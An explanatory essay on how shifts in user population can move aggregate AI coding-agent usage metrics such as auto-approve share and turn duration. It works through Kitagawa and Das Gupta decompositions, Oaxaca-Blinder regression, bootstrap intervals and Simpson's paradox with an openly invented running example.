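# Separating population change from behavior change in AI agent usage trends

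## How an average can move when no user changes

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example to run code, edit files, open web pages or send messages. It keeps going until it finishes the task or needs something from its user. Stein's *How are AI agents used?*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools and found that software development and IT accounted for 90% of downloads. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex supply much of the published data on how people use agents. A session is one continuous piece of work with such an agent. Within a session, a turn runs from the user's prompt until the agent stops.

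Much of the interest in these data concerns autonomy, a word with at least two meanings. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines it as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to act without user involvement. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats it as a property of a deployment, which the model, the user and the product shape together. Usage data measure this second kind of autonomy, which can change when many beginners sign up even though the agent's designed level of autonomy stays the same.

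Four measures recur. Turn duration is the time from when the agent starts working to when it stops, whether because it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The auto-approve share is the share of sessions in which the user lets the agent act without confirming each action. The interruption rate is the share of turns in which the user stops the agent while it is working. The risk score is a language model's rating of a single tool call, read in context. Anthropic's scale runs from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). All four measures are proxies. For example, a faster model shortens turns even if no one supervises it more closely.

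They also all depend on who is using the product, and that has changed quickly. Anthropic announced on February 12, 2026 that weekly active users of Claude Code had doubled since January 1. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users in June, over six times the number in February. About 20% were knowledge workers, who mainly wanted things such as reports and spreadsheets. Their numbers were growing more than three times as fast as the developers'. By late August Codex had reached about 20 million users, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), while Claude Code's four-week growth had slowed to 5.2%.

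A growth figure alone is enough to calculate the minimum share of later users who were not active in the earlier week. If the weekly user count grows by a factor of $G$, at most $1/G$ of the later users can have been active in the earlier week, so at least $1 - 1/G$ were not. That minimum is one half for Claude Code's doubling, more than five sixths for Codex between February and June, and only about 5% for Claude Code in those four slower weeks of summer. Not all of these users are beginners, though. January 1 falls in a holiday season, and some of the people missing from that week's count were probably existing users on vacation.

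### What Anthropic sampled in February 2026

Anthropic's study, published on February 18, drew on two sources with different limitations. One was its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from this traffic. Claude rated each call for risk and autonomy, and Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged their scores. It describes the scores as comparative indicators rather than precise measurements. Anthropic could not reliably join separate API requests into sessions or directly measure how long someone had been a user. If the average risk score on the API rose next year, Anthropic could not tell from this kind of data whether long-standing users were taking more risks or riskier users had joined.

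Claude Code was the other source. Because it is Anthropic's own product, Anthropic can link requests across sessions and follow a piece of work from start to finish. The turn duration figures cover all interactive Claude Code usage, while the experience figures cover only users who signed up after September 19, 2025. To learn why stops happened, Anthropic had Claude analyze 500,000 human interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. This data is much richer, but it covers a single product that people overwhelmingly use for programming.

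The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, even as the longest turns nearly doubled in length and then shortened somewhat. Anthropic acknowledged that such a series can show little by itself. It described the user base as "rapidly growing—and thus changing", and noted that, at the same time, faster models and parallel subagents were shortening turns while more ambitious tasks were lengthening them. "We can't measure these changes in isolation", it wrote, so the figures show only the net effect. One explanation it offered for the longest turns shortening after mid-January was that the user base had doubled between January and mid-February.

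Anthropic also used the influx of new users to explain the flat median. They have less experience and give the agent less latitude, so their arrival could hold the median down even as long-standing users' turns grew longer. This is plausible, since the study finds that experienced users auto-approve more. But the median would be just as flat if neither group's ordinary turns had changed in length. Telling these explanations apart would require separate medians for new and long-standing users.

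Even with a second dataset, it is hard to judge how much the population can matter. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) applied similar measures to developers on public GitHub repositories who had opted in to a tool that logs their sessions. In its Claude Code data, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds, less than half of Anthropic's figure, and users interrupted 4.5% of turns. That rate is closer to the 5% Anthropic reports for beginners than to the roughly 9% it reports for experienced users, even though *SWE-chat* describes its developers as early adopters, who might be expected to resemble the experienced group. Experience alone therefore does not explain the gap between the datasets. They also cover different months, and the two teams may count turns and interruptions differently.

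### Share times rate

The arithmetic underneath all of this is short. Divide the sessions into groups, where a group is any subset for which an analyst computes a separate rate, such as the sessions of new users. Every session must fall into exactly one group. Then the aggregate rate, the figure computed over all usage at once, is

$$R = \sum_g s_g \, r_g$$

where $s_g$ is group $g$'s share of all sessions and $r_g$ is the rate inside that group. This is an identity, true of any data whatever the users are doing. It follows that $R$ can change only if some share changes, some rate changes, or both.

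The within-group change is the part of a change in $R$ that comes from rates changing inside the groups, and the composition effect is the part that comes from groups gaining or losing share.

Demographers and epidemiologists have long used this idea. *Validation, Replication, and Sensitivity Testing of Heckman-Type Selection Models* treats the overall prevalence of HIV as a weighted average over sex and age groups, which can shift because prevalence changes within the groups or because the groups change size. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa developed a method for dividing a difference between two rates into these two parts, and *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* traces it back to older techniques for standardizing death rates. *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations* explains that the method works whenever one quantity is the product of two others, one of which is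 a composition.

The two parts can have opposite signs. In *Epidemiological shift in age distribution of dengue in Thailand, 2005–2024*, the yearly incidence of dengue rises from 95.67 to 120.24 per 100,000 people between 2005–2009 and 2020–2024. Higher rates within age groups added 43.91, but the change in age mix subtracted 19.33 because children, who have by far the highest rates, had become a smaller share of the population. The total therefore rose by little more than half of what the higher rates added.

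When the identity is applied to agents instead of patients, the shares must use the same unit as the rate. If the rate is per session, then $s_g$ is a share of sessions, and a person who runs forty sessions a week counts forty times as much as a person who runs one. Anthropic's API sample consists of tool calls, so a deployment that makes hundreds of small file edits counts far more in the totals than one that finishes a job in two calls. Anthropic lists this among the study's limitations. The identity also holds for a mean turn duration or a mean risk score, with group means in place of group rates. It does not hold for medians or the 99.9th percentile, so the longest turns need a different method.

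### A running example

The following numbers are invented, and the sections after this one reuse them. A coding agent has two groups of users. New users have run fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users have run 50 or more. In the first period each group accounts for half of all sessions. New users run 20% of their sessions on auto-approve and experienced users 40%. The aggregate is

$$0.5 \times 20\% + 0.5 \times 40\% = 30\%.$$

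Suppose first that a wave of signups raises new users' share of sessions to 80% and that both groups behave exactly as before. The aggregate becomes $0.8 \times 20\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 24\%$. This drop of six percentage points is entirely a composition effect, because nobody has become more cautious.

Now let behavior change as well. This is the version that the later sections use:

| | Share of sessions, before | Auto-approve, before | Share of sessions, after | Auto-approve, after |
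|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users | 50% | 20% | 80% | 24% |
| Experienced users | 50% | 40% | 20% | 46% |
| All sessions | 100% | 30% | 100% | 28.4% |

Both groups have become more willing to let the agent run, but the aggregate has fallen by 1.6 points, to $0.8 \times 24\% + 0.2 \times 46\% = 28.4\%$. Kitagawa's method splits this change into a within-group effect of +4.7 points and a composition effect of −6.3 points.

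Suppose experienced users ran 500 sessions in both periods, while new users' sessions rose from 500 to 2,000. Auto-approve sessions would then rise from 300 of 1,000 to 710 of 2,500. The auto-approve rate would fall even though the number of sessions without step-by-step approval more than doubled.

The starting rates are close to real ones, since Anthropic found full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions and in over 40% by 750 sessions. The shares are invented because Anthropic's post gives rates by experience level but not the share of sessions at each level, so an outsider cannot put the real numbers into the identity.

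"New" and "experienced" users are grouped by tenure, meaning how long, or for how many sessions, someone has used the product, whereas a signup cohort is the set of users who joined in the same period. A person who joined in October always belongs to the October cohort but leaves the group of new users at the fiftieth session. Suppose a user auto-approves 20% of sessions while new and 40% once experienced. That user has changed, but if the rates of the two groups stay the same, the change appears in the arithmetic as a shift in shares. A composition effect between tenure groups can therefore include real learning. The fall to 24% involves no change in any user only if the extra sessions came from new arrivals and nobody crossed from one group to the other.

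Some published trends don't divide users into groups at all. AISI found that tools for taking action, as opposed to tools for perceiving or reasoning, rose from 24% to 65% of monthly agent-tool downloads over 16 months, mostly through growth in computer-use and browser tools. The download shares would be the same whether developers who used to download read-only tools moved on to riskier ones or new developers arrived who had wanted browser agents from the start.

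### Why the cause of a trend matters

In the example, experienced users now skip approval in nearly half of their sessions, so they need a clear view of what the agent is doing and an easy way to stop it. Anthropic recommended that product developers invest in both because experienced users shift from approving single actions to watching and stepping in. A company that saw only the fall from 30% to 28.4% might wrongly conclude that its users had grown more careful, and might put off work on supervising unattended agents.

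If an average moves because many beginners have joined, better guidance for them and help recovering when a session goes wrong would make more sense than retraining the model. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated from each transcript how expert the user seemed at the task. In a typical novice session, each prompt set off about five actions by the agent, compared with twelve in an expert session. Novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, while everyone else abandoned 5–7%. If many more novices joined, the average number of actions per prompt would fall and the share of abandoned sessions would rise, even though the model was as good as before. The parallel with tenure is loose, however, because Anthropic rated expertise task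 by task. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner at Rust, however long they have used Claude Code.

A low auto-approve share among beginners is also not good evidence that they are supervising the agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97% of the prompts they saw. A newcomer who manually approves every prompt lowers the aggregate auto-approve rate, but may be reviewing no more than an experienced user who has turned the prompts off.

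## Splitting a change into composition and within-group parts

Kitagawa published her method in 1955 under the title *Components of a Difference between Two Rates*. It starts from the identity $R = \sum_g s_g r_g$, written once for each period. Let $s_{g0}$ and $r_{g0}$ be group $g$'s share and rate in the first period, and $s_{g1}$ and $r_{g1}$ its share and rate in the second. The aggregate rate then changes by

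$$R_1 - R_0 = \sum_g \left( s_{g1} r_{g1} - s_{g0} r_{g0} \right).$$

Inside each bracket both the share and the rate have moved. One way to separate them is to move the share first, with the rate still at its old value, and then move the rate:

$$s_{g1} r_{g1} - s_{g0} r_{g0} = (s_{g1} - s_{g0})\, r_{g0} + s_{g1}\, (r_{g1} - r_{g0}).$$

Moving the rate first gives a different split of the same total:

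$$s_{g1} r_{g1} - s_{g0} r_{g0} = s_{g0}\, (r_{g1} - r_{g0}) + (s_{g1} - s_{g0})\, r_{g1}.$$

Both lines are exact. Averaging them and summing over the groups gives Kitagawa's formula:

$$R_1 - R_0 = \underbrace{\sum_g (s_{g1} - s_{g0}) \, \frac{r_{g0} + r_{g1}}{2}}_{\text{composition effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_g (r_{g1} - r_{g0}) \, \frac{s_{g0} + s_{g1}}{2}}_{\text{within-group change}}$$

In the running example, new users' share of sessions rises by 30 percentage points and experienced users' share falls by 30. Over the two periods, new users' auto-approve rate averages 22% and experienced users' rate averages 43%. The composition effect is

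$$0.30 \times 22 - 0.30 \times 43 = 6.6 - 12.9 = -6.3 \text{ points.}$$

New users' rate rises by 4 points and their share averages 65%. Experienced users' rate rises by 6 points and their share averages 35%. The within-group change is

$$0.65 \times 4 + 0.35 \times 6 = 2.6 + 2.1 = +4.7 \text{ points,}$$

and the two parts add up to the observed −1.6.

The within-group terms, 2.6 and 2.1, can be interpreted separately for each group, but the composition terms, 6.6 and −12.9, can't. The arrival of new users lowered the aggregate, even though their term is +6.6. Subtracting the same constant from every rate before multiplying by the change in share corrects this. The total stays the same because changes in share always sum to zero. If the constant is 29.2%, the average of the two aggregates, the terms become −2.2 for new users and −4.1 for experienced users. Both are negative because a group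 with a below-average rate grew and a group with an above-average rate shrank.

### The interaction term and the choice of base

An analyst can also weight everything by first-period values. The composition effect is then $0.30 \times 20 - 0.30 \times 40 = -6.0$ points and the within-group change is $0.50 \times 4 + 0.50 \times 6 = +5.0$. These add up to −1.0, which leaves 0.6 points of the fall unexplained. The remainder is the interaction term,

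$$\sum_g (s_{g1} - s_{g0})(r_{g1} - r_{g0}) = 0.30 \times 4 - 0.30 \times 6 = -0.6.$$

The interaction arises because shares and rates changed at the same time. Thirty percent of sessions now belong to a group whose rate rose by 4 points instead of 6, and 30% of that two-point difference is 0.6 points. If both groups' rates had risen by the same amount, the interaction would have been zero.

| Weights | Composition | Within-group | Interaction | Total |
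|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of both periods | −6.3 | +4.7 | none | −1.6 |
| First-period values | −6.0 | +5.0 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| Second-period values | −6.6 | +4.4 | +0.6 | −1.6 |
| Old rates, new shares | −6.0 | +4.4 | none | −1.6 |

With two groups, the composition effect is the shift in share times the gap between the groups' rates, so it depends on which period is the base. The gap was 20 points in the first period and 22 in the second. A 30-point shift therefore lowers the overall rate by 6.0 points with the first period as the base and 6.6 with the second.

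The choice barely matters here, but it can matter a lot. Suppose the company turns auto-approve on by default for new accounts. New users' rate rises from 20% to 50%, experienced users' rate rises from 40% to 44%, and the shares shift as before. The aggregate rises from 30% to 48.8%. The composition effect is −6.0 points at the old rates but +1.8 at the new rates, since new users now have the higher rate. Averaging the two gives −2.1, which hides the difference in sign. The interaction term of +7.8 is more informative in this case, because it shows that the growing group also had the largest change in rate.

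Das Gupta (1993), in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for the US Census Bureau, argued against having an interaction term. The US birth rate fell from 19.435 per 1,000 people in 1940 to 15.899 in 1988, a drop of 3.536. With 1940 as the base, lower birth rates within age and sex groups account for 2.940 of the drop and the changed age and sex structure for 0.620, which together overshoot it by 0.024. Using averages of the 1940 and 1988 values instead, the two parts are 2.928 and 0.608, which add up to the full drop. Das Gupta saw no reason to favor 1940, and quoted Kitagawa's argument that rates and composition are "seldom independent", so the average composition over the period is a logical set of weights. He added that absorbing the interaction into the two parts does not change which factor looks more important. That is true of his example, where the interaction is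 under 1% of the change, but it is less reassuring when the interaction is 7.8 points out of 18.8.

Averaging has one practical advantage. If an analyst swaps the two periods, each part changes sign but keeps its size. With first-period weights, by contrast, the composition effect in the running example is −6.0 going forward and +6.6 going backward.

### Standardized rates and longer series

Demographers had an older way to take composition out of a comparison, called direct standardization. The analyst picks one fixed set of shares $s^*_g$ and recomputes each period's aggregate with it:

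$$R^{\text{std}}_t = \sum_g s^*_g \, r_{gt}.$$

With first-period shares as the standard, the auto-approve rate rises from 30% to 35%. With second-period shares it rises from 24% to 28.4%, and with average shares from 27% to 31.7%. These increases of 5.0, 4.4 and 4.7 points match the within-group figures in the table. The choice of standard therefore determines the decomposition, and Das Gupta made this link the center of his manual.

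Sometimes an unaveraged standard makes sense. For example, a company that wants to know what its auto-approve rate would be today with last January's mix of users should use January's shares, which give a rate of 35%.

On a dashboard that tracks the rate every month, Kitagawa's parts for successive months need not add up to the parts for the whole span. Suppose the running example has a third period in which the groups return to half of sessions each, while their rates stay at 24% and 46%, so the aggregate is 35%. Comparing the third period directly with the first gives a composition effect of zero, as it should, and a within-group change of +5.0. Adding up the two steps gives a composition effect of $-6.3 + 6.6 = +0.3$ and a within-group change of +4.7, even though the mix of users is the same as in the first period. Das Gupta devoted his last chapter to formulas that handle all periods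 together. A simpler remedy is to use a single standard for the whole series, which works as long as every group has enough sessions in every period.

Vaupel and Canudas Romo (2002), in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, treated change as continuous. If $k_g$ is the growth rate of group $g$'s sessions and $\bar{k}$ is the growth rate of all sessions, then differentiating the identity gives

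$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \sum_g s_g \frac{dr_g}{dt} + \sum_g s_g \,(k_g - \bar{k})\, r_g.$$

The second sum is the share-weighted covariance between each group's rate and the group's growth rate. The interaction term disappears because the product of two infinitesimal changes is negligible. This gives a quick check for a fast-growing product. If the fastest-growing groups have the lowest rates, composition is pulling the aggregate down.

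### Several factors and the order of replacement

The two lines that Kitagawa's formula averages are both stepwise replacements. The analyst starts from the first period, replaces one input at a time with its second-period value, and records how much the aggregate changes at each step. Replacing shares first gives −6.0 for composition and +4.4 for rates, while replacing rates first gives −6.6 for composition and +5.0 for rates. The results differ because the inputs are multiplied together, so each input's effect depends on what the analyst has already replaced.

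The spread widens with more inputs. Suppose a company tracks auto-approved actions per user per week, which is the product of sessions per user, the share of sessions on auto-approve, and actions per auto-approved session. If these go from 10, 30% and 20 to 8, 40% and 30, the product rises from 60 to 96. If the analyst replaces sessions per user first, the drop from 10 to 8 lowers the total by $2 \times 0.3 \times 20 = 12$ actions. If the analyst replaces it last, the same drop lowers the total by $2 \times 0.4 \times 30 = 24$, twice as much, though only the order has changed.

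Das Gupta solved this by giving all factors equal treatment. For a product of three factors with first-period values $A, B, C$ and second-period values $a, b, c$, the effect of the first factor is

$$(a - A)\left[\frac{bc + BC}{3} + \frac{bC + Bc}{6}\right],$$

and the other two have the same form. In the example the effects are −17.7 for sessions per user, +22.3 for the auto-approve share and +31.3 for actions per session, which add up to the 36 extra actions.

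The weights of one third and one sixth come from counting the six possible orders of three factors. A given factor comes first in two orders, last in two, and second in two, once after each of the other two factors. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players according to what each adds on joining, also averages over every order. Kitagawa's formula is the case with two players.

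The computation needed to average over all orders grows quickly with the number of inputs. In *The groupwise decomposition*, Paglino (2026) compared several general methods on the gap in life expectancy between large US cities and the whole country. Stepwise replacement, averaged over one order and its reverse, gave unreasonable results, which Paglino attributed to its strong dependence on order. A full average over the 114 inputs would have required calculating more than $10^{34}$ life expectancies. His own method averages over whole groups of people instead of single inputs, with the same weights of one third and one sixth when there are three groups.

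A second kind of extension classifies sessions in two ways at once, say by tenure and by type of project, and measures how much each classification contributes to the composition effect. This is difficult because the two classifications overlap. Das Gupta wrote each combination of tenure group and project type's share of all sessions as a product of two terms, one for each classification. The term for tenure is the geometric mean of the tenure group's share of all sessions and its share of sessions of that project type. The term for project type is defined the same way, with the two classifications swapped.

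Das Gupta tried his method on Kitagawa's data, which concerned men in two cities between 1940 and 1949. Men in Los Angeles had held 3.145 jobs on average, and men in Philadelphia 2.379. Of the 0.766 difference, migrant status accounted for 0.330 and time in the labor force for 0.024. The remaining 0.412 came from differences between men in the same categories. Kitagawa had left 7% of the difference as a joint effect of the two classifications, which Das Gupta's method divides equally between them.

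Classifying sessions by an additional variable can also shift part of the within-group change into the composition effect. Suppose new users auto-approve 30% of sessions on personal projects and 15% on work projects, in both periods. If personal projects go from one third of their sessions to 60%, new users' overall rate rises from 20% to 24%, as in the running example, even though their rate on each kind of project hasn't changed. With this finer grouping, the within-group change falls from +4.7 to +2.1 points and the composition effect goes from −6.3 to −3.7. The within-group change therefore always depends on how the groups are defined. Das Gupta pointed out that finer groups don't always shrink it.

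### The regression version

Groups are awkward when a characteristic is continuous, such as the number of sessions a user has already run. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder independently published a regression method for such cases, and both used it on wage gaps. The analyst fits a linear regression separately in each period. Let $\bar{Y}$ be the average outcome, $\bar{X}$ the average characteristics and $b$ the fitted coefficients. With the average coefficients $b^* = (b_0 + b_1)/2$ as the reference,

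$$\bar{Y}_1 - \bar{Y}_0 = \underbrace{(\bar{X}_1 - \bar{X}_0)'\, b^*}_{\text{explained}} + \underbrace{\bar{X}_1'(b_1 - b^*) + \bar{X}_0'(b^* - b_0)}_{\text{unexplained}}.$$

The explained part plays the role of the composition effect and the unexplained part that of the within-group change.

*Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, by Oaxaca and Eva Sierminska, explains when the two methods give the same result. The outcome must be binary, every characteristic must be coded as yes-or-no indicators for mutually exclusive categories, the regression must be ordinary least squares, and both methods must use the same reference values. The running example meets these conditions. Regressing auto-approve (yes or no) on indicators for new and experienced users gives coefficients of 0.20 and 0.40 in the first period and 0.24 and 0.46 in the second, which are the group rates.

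The condition that the outcome be binary seems stricter than the algebra requires, because least squares on a full set of indicators returns the group averages for any numerical outcome. Kitagawa's example was an average number of jobs. With two or more characteristics, the regression needs an indicator for every combination of categories. Otherwise, its coefficients won't reproduce the rate for each combination.

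The older method is especially useful to outsiders because it needs only shares and rates, not individual records, as *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* also points out. An AI company could publish a small table of both so that anyone could split its trend, without exposing any user's sessions.

The regression version also assumes a straight-line relationship between experience and auto-approval. Suppose that in both periods, users auto-approve 20% of sessions when they have no experience, 40% after 50 sessions and 40% after 100. These three levels account for 10%, 10% and 80% of sessions in the first period, and 45%, 45% and 10% in the second. The aggregate rate falls from 38% to 31%, entirely because of the change in composition. But a line fitted to the second period is steeper, because more of the sessions lie on the rising part of the curve. The regression method therefore gives an explained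 part of −11.5 points and an unexplained part of +4.5, as though comparable users had become more willing to auto-approve. Kitagawa's formula, with the three experience levels as groups, gives −7 points for composition and zero for within-group change.

More flexible models don't always remove the problem. In *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025) considered a jobs program that helps one city more than another, which could be because of the participants or the local labor market. Common methods can attribute the difference to the wrong one. Even a well-fitted model can only use the characteristics in the data. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, which applied the Oaxaca-Blinder method to ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, notes that the unexplained part also includes the effects of unobserved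 factors. For agents, those could include the user's profession or how much damage a mistake would do.

### Confidence intervals when users have many sessions

Kitagawa's and Das Gupta's formulas treat shares and rates as known numbers. In a sample of usage they are estimates, and they are less precise than the number of sessions suggests. Someone who auto-approves one session will probably auto-approve the next, so forty sessions from one person carry far less information than forty sessions from forty people.

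When each user contributes $m$ sessions, and the correlation between two sessions by the same user is $\rho$, the variance of an average is $1 + (m - 1)\rho$ times what it would be if sessions were independent. If each period has 10,000 sessions from a different set of 250 users who run 40 each, and $\rho$ is 0.5, the variance is 20.5 times as large. Treating sessions as independent gives a standard error of about 0.65 points for the change in the running example, so a fall of 1.6 points seems unlikely to be noise. The correct standard error is about 2.9 points, so the fall could easily be noise.

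The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples users:

1. Draw users at random with replacement until the sample has as many users as the original.
2. Keep all of each drawn user's sessions, from both periods if the user appears in both. A user drawn twice counts twice.
3. Recompute the shares and the rates, then the composition effect and the within-group change.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or so. The middle 95% of the results for each part is its confidence interval.

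The shares need recomputing each time because a few heavy users can move them too. *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data* (2013) tested bootstraps on three datasets. On all three, the version that treated observations as independent would have led to wrong conclusions about whether an effect existed and in which direction. In *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement* (2024), resampling whole customers 500 times made the standard error of the average selling price in one retail dataset more than 100 times larger, because many customers had bought tens or hundreds of the same product. Heavy users of coding agents could have a similar effect on session data.

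Computing time is trivial for the simple formula but becomes a constraint with the more general methods. Paglino estimated that a thousand repetitions would take about 50 seconds with his method and 12 hours with a standard alternative.

The total and its parts each need their own uncertainty interval, because the formula will split any difference, even one that is only noise. In an example from Das Gupta's manual, the share of Americans who moved house rose from 17.790% in 1975–76 to 18.136% in 1986–87, a difference that was not statistically significant. The method still divided it into +0.591 points from higher mobility within groups, −0.575 points from a changed age structure and some smaller effects. A small total can also be the sum of large, well-measured parts that nearly cancel.

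### Metric trees at technology companies

Technology companies run this arithmetic automatically over many metrics at once. *Hierarchical Summarization of Metric Changes* (Ruhl, Sundararajan and Yan, 2017) describes an early system that focused on locating a change, using an algorithm that Google applied in AdWords, its advertising product. The data form several hierarchies, such as one for country, state and city and another for industry. The algorithm looks for a short list of non-overlapping segments that together account for as much of the change as possible. If segments could overlap, the same drop in employment could appear under both California and construction.

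The basic form of the algorithm scores each segment by the absolute change in its metric and does not separate shares from rates. In the running example, the number of auto-approved sessions rose from 300 to 710. The algorithm would pick out new users because they account for 380 of the 410 extra sessions, even though nearly all of that increase came from growth in their numbers.

Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, described a system in use at Amazon that does separate them. It covers more than 130 metrics in a tree. At the top, revenue is units sold times average price, and average price is in turn a weighted average over groups of sales, such as those with and without a deal. For weighted averages, the contributions of group $g$ are

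$$\text{share effect} = (s_{g1} - s_{g0})(r_{g0} - R_0), \qquad \text{rate effect} = (r_{g1} - r_{g0})\, s_{g1}.$$

Subtracting $R_0$ lets readers interpret the share effect for each group separately. In the running example, it is −3.0 for each group. The rate effects are 3.2 for new users and 1.2 for experienced users, so the totals are −6.0 and +4.4, as shown in the last row of the table above. The system counts the interaction as part of the rate effect, so it shows no separate interaction term. It then works down the tree, scaling each child's contribution by its parent's.

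The rule for unchanged metrics is a weakness when analyzing usage trends. When a parent's change is exactly zero, everything below it gets a contribution of zero. If a composition effect of −5 points canceled out a within-group change of +5 points, the auto-approve rate would be flat and the tree would show zero contribution from both, even though both are large.

Zhou and colleagues were more concerned that the tree treats its branches as independent. In one simulation they changed only the price, which caused sales volume to change, and the original tree wrongly identified volume as the root cause. Their correction uses old data to estimate how many units would have sold at the new price, and attributes to volume only the difference between that estimate and actual sales. In one real application, the corrected system took 1.6 seconds on a laptop, about 400 times faster than a full causal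 model.

They also rejected averaging over orders where the causal order is known. If price affects volume and never the reverse, half of the orders in the average describe something that cannot happen. They disagree here with Kitagawa and Das Gupta, and coding agents could support either side. A person must sign up before they can choose a setting, which favors replacing shares first. But the choice of setting can also change the shares. Someone who stops approving each action may start running several agents at once, and so account for more sessions. Part of the apparent composition effect is then a result of behavior. Zhou and colleagues thought independence was usually a reasonable assumption for weighted averages in their own business. Where a rate influences its own share, they suggested moving part of the share effect to the rate. For agents, counting users instead of sessions would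 avoid the feedback from people running several agents at once.

### Why neither part is a cause

Kitagawa's formula lacks the assumptions about what affects what that give the corrected tree its causal content. Das Gupta stated that his "effects" describe associations and that other forces may produce them. In one of his examples, 24.23 of every 1,000 non-White babies in the United States in 1960 died in the first weeks of life, compared with 15.32 of every 1,000 White babies. Differences in birth weight accounted for 10.19 deaths per 1,000, more than the entire gap of 8.91. That result shows a health department where to look, but it does not explain why so many non-White babies were born underweight.

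A single event can also produce both the composition part and the within-group part. Suppose a company releases a better model. The news brings in thousands of beginners, and experienced users find they can leave the agent alone for longer. The release would have produced both the −6.3 and the +4.7. An analyst who reported that the auto-approve rate fell "because of new users" would have the arithmetic right but would miss that the same release made everyone more willing to let the agent run.

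## When the total and every group move in opposite directions

In the running example, new users and experienced users both auto-approve more of their sessions than before, yet the overall rate falls from 30% to 28.4%. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the total reverses inside every group. The term also covers trends that vanish inside every group, such as the fall from 30% to 24% when nobody's behavior changed. The paradox is named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951, but *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) traces it to papers from 1899 and 1903. Those papers and Simpson's own described associations that disappear when an analyst combines the groups. A full reversal first appeared in print in 1934.

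### How large the shift in shares must be

Suppose that two groups make up all sessions and that both groups' rates rise. Let $d$ be the increase in new users' share, which is also the decrease in experienced users' share. Kitagawa's formula then becomes

$$R_1 - R_0 = W - d\,(\bar{r}_E - \bar{r}_N),$$

where $W$ is the within-group change, and $\bar{r}_E$ and $\bar{r}_N$ are the experienced and new users' rates, each averaged over the two periods. The total therefore falls when

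$$d\,(\bar{r}_E - \bar{r}_N) > W.$$

For the total to fall while every group rises, the gap between the groups' rates, multiplied by the shift in shares, has to exceed the average rise inside the groups. In the running example, the gap of 21 points times the shift of 0.3 is 6.3 points, which is more than the average rise of 4.7 points.

If fewer people had signed up and new users' share had risen to 70% instead of 80%, with the same rates, the total would have risen slightly, to 30.6%, instead of falling. At a share of about 73%, the total would have stayed the same.

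Sometimes the rates alone rule out a reversal. The total always lies between the lowest and highest group rates, so if the lowest rate in the second period is above the highest rate in the first, the total must have risen whatever happened to the shares. Here the lowest later rate (24%) is well below the highest earlier one (40%), so a reversal is possible.

Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018), in *Can you Trust the Trend?*, derived two conditions that every such reversal must meet. For a trend over time, the mix of groups must change, and the groups must have different rates at the same point in time. The proof differentiates the total, as Vaupel and Canudas Romo did. If no group's rate is rising, a rising total can only come from the term for changing shares. That term is zero if the shares are constant, and also if all groups have the same rate, because then the changes in share cancel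 out. A trend can meet both conditions without a reversal, as in the version of the example in which new users reach 70%.

Coding agents easily meet both conditions, so the direction of the total depends on the sizes of the changes. Anthropic found a gap of roughly 20 points between newer and highly experienced users. With that gap, every 10-point shift in share toward new users lowers the total by about 2 points, enough to cancel a 2-point rise within the groups.

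### Admissions, comments and answers

The best-known case compares men and women instead of two time periods. In 1975 Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which had admitted a smaller fraction of its female applicants than of its male applicants. Within departments, which are the groups here, women did as well as men, and in some slightly better. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) explains that the departments that women preferred had lower admission rates for both sexes.

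*Averaging Gone Wrong* (Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) reports this reversal in a trend over time. It covers 1.17 billion comments on the discussion site Reddit, with users grouped by the year of their first post. Between 2010 and 2013, the average comment became 10% shorter, even though comments became longer in every group of users already on the site.

| Year of first post | Average comment length, 2010 | Average comment length, 2013 | Change |
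|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 or earlier | 223 | 244 | +9% |
| 2008 | 204 | 225 | +10% |
| 2009 | 189 | 214 | +13% |
| 2010 | 184 | 199 | +8% |
| 2011 | – | 177 | – |
| 2012 | – | 167 | – |
| 2013 | – | 164 | – |
| All users | 193 | 174 | −10% |

A great many users joined later, and they wrote shorter comments. Given the averages in the table, the overall average for 2013 could be as low as 174 only if people who had joined by 2010 wrote at most about three in ten of that year's comments. A site manager who saw only the overall average might have urged people to write longer comments when they were already doing so.

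Whether a reversal appears depends on the years compared, because Barbosa and colleagues found that comment length drops sharply soon after people join and then climbs. Between 2009 and 2010 the overall average fell from 208 to 193, but no cohort's average rose, so those two years show no reversal. Unlike in the running example, the fall came from users who weren't there at the start. Kitagawa's formula needs a rate for every group in both periods, so it can't split this change without an assumption about what the missing rates would have been.

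Alipourfard and colleagues found a reversal within sessions. They studied answers posted between 2008 and 2014 on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where the person asking can accept one answer as the best. A session ended when someone went more than 100 minutes without posting another answer. Across all sessions, askers were more likely to accept an answer the later it came in a session. Among sessions of the same length, they were less likely to accept each successive answer.

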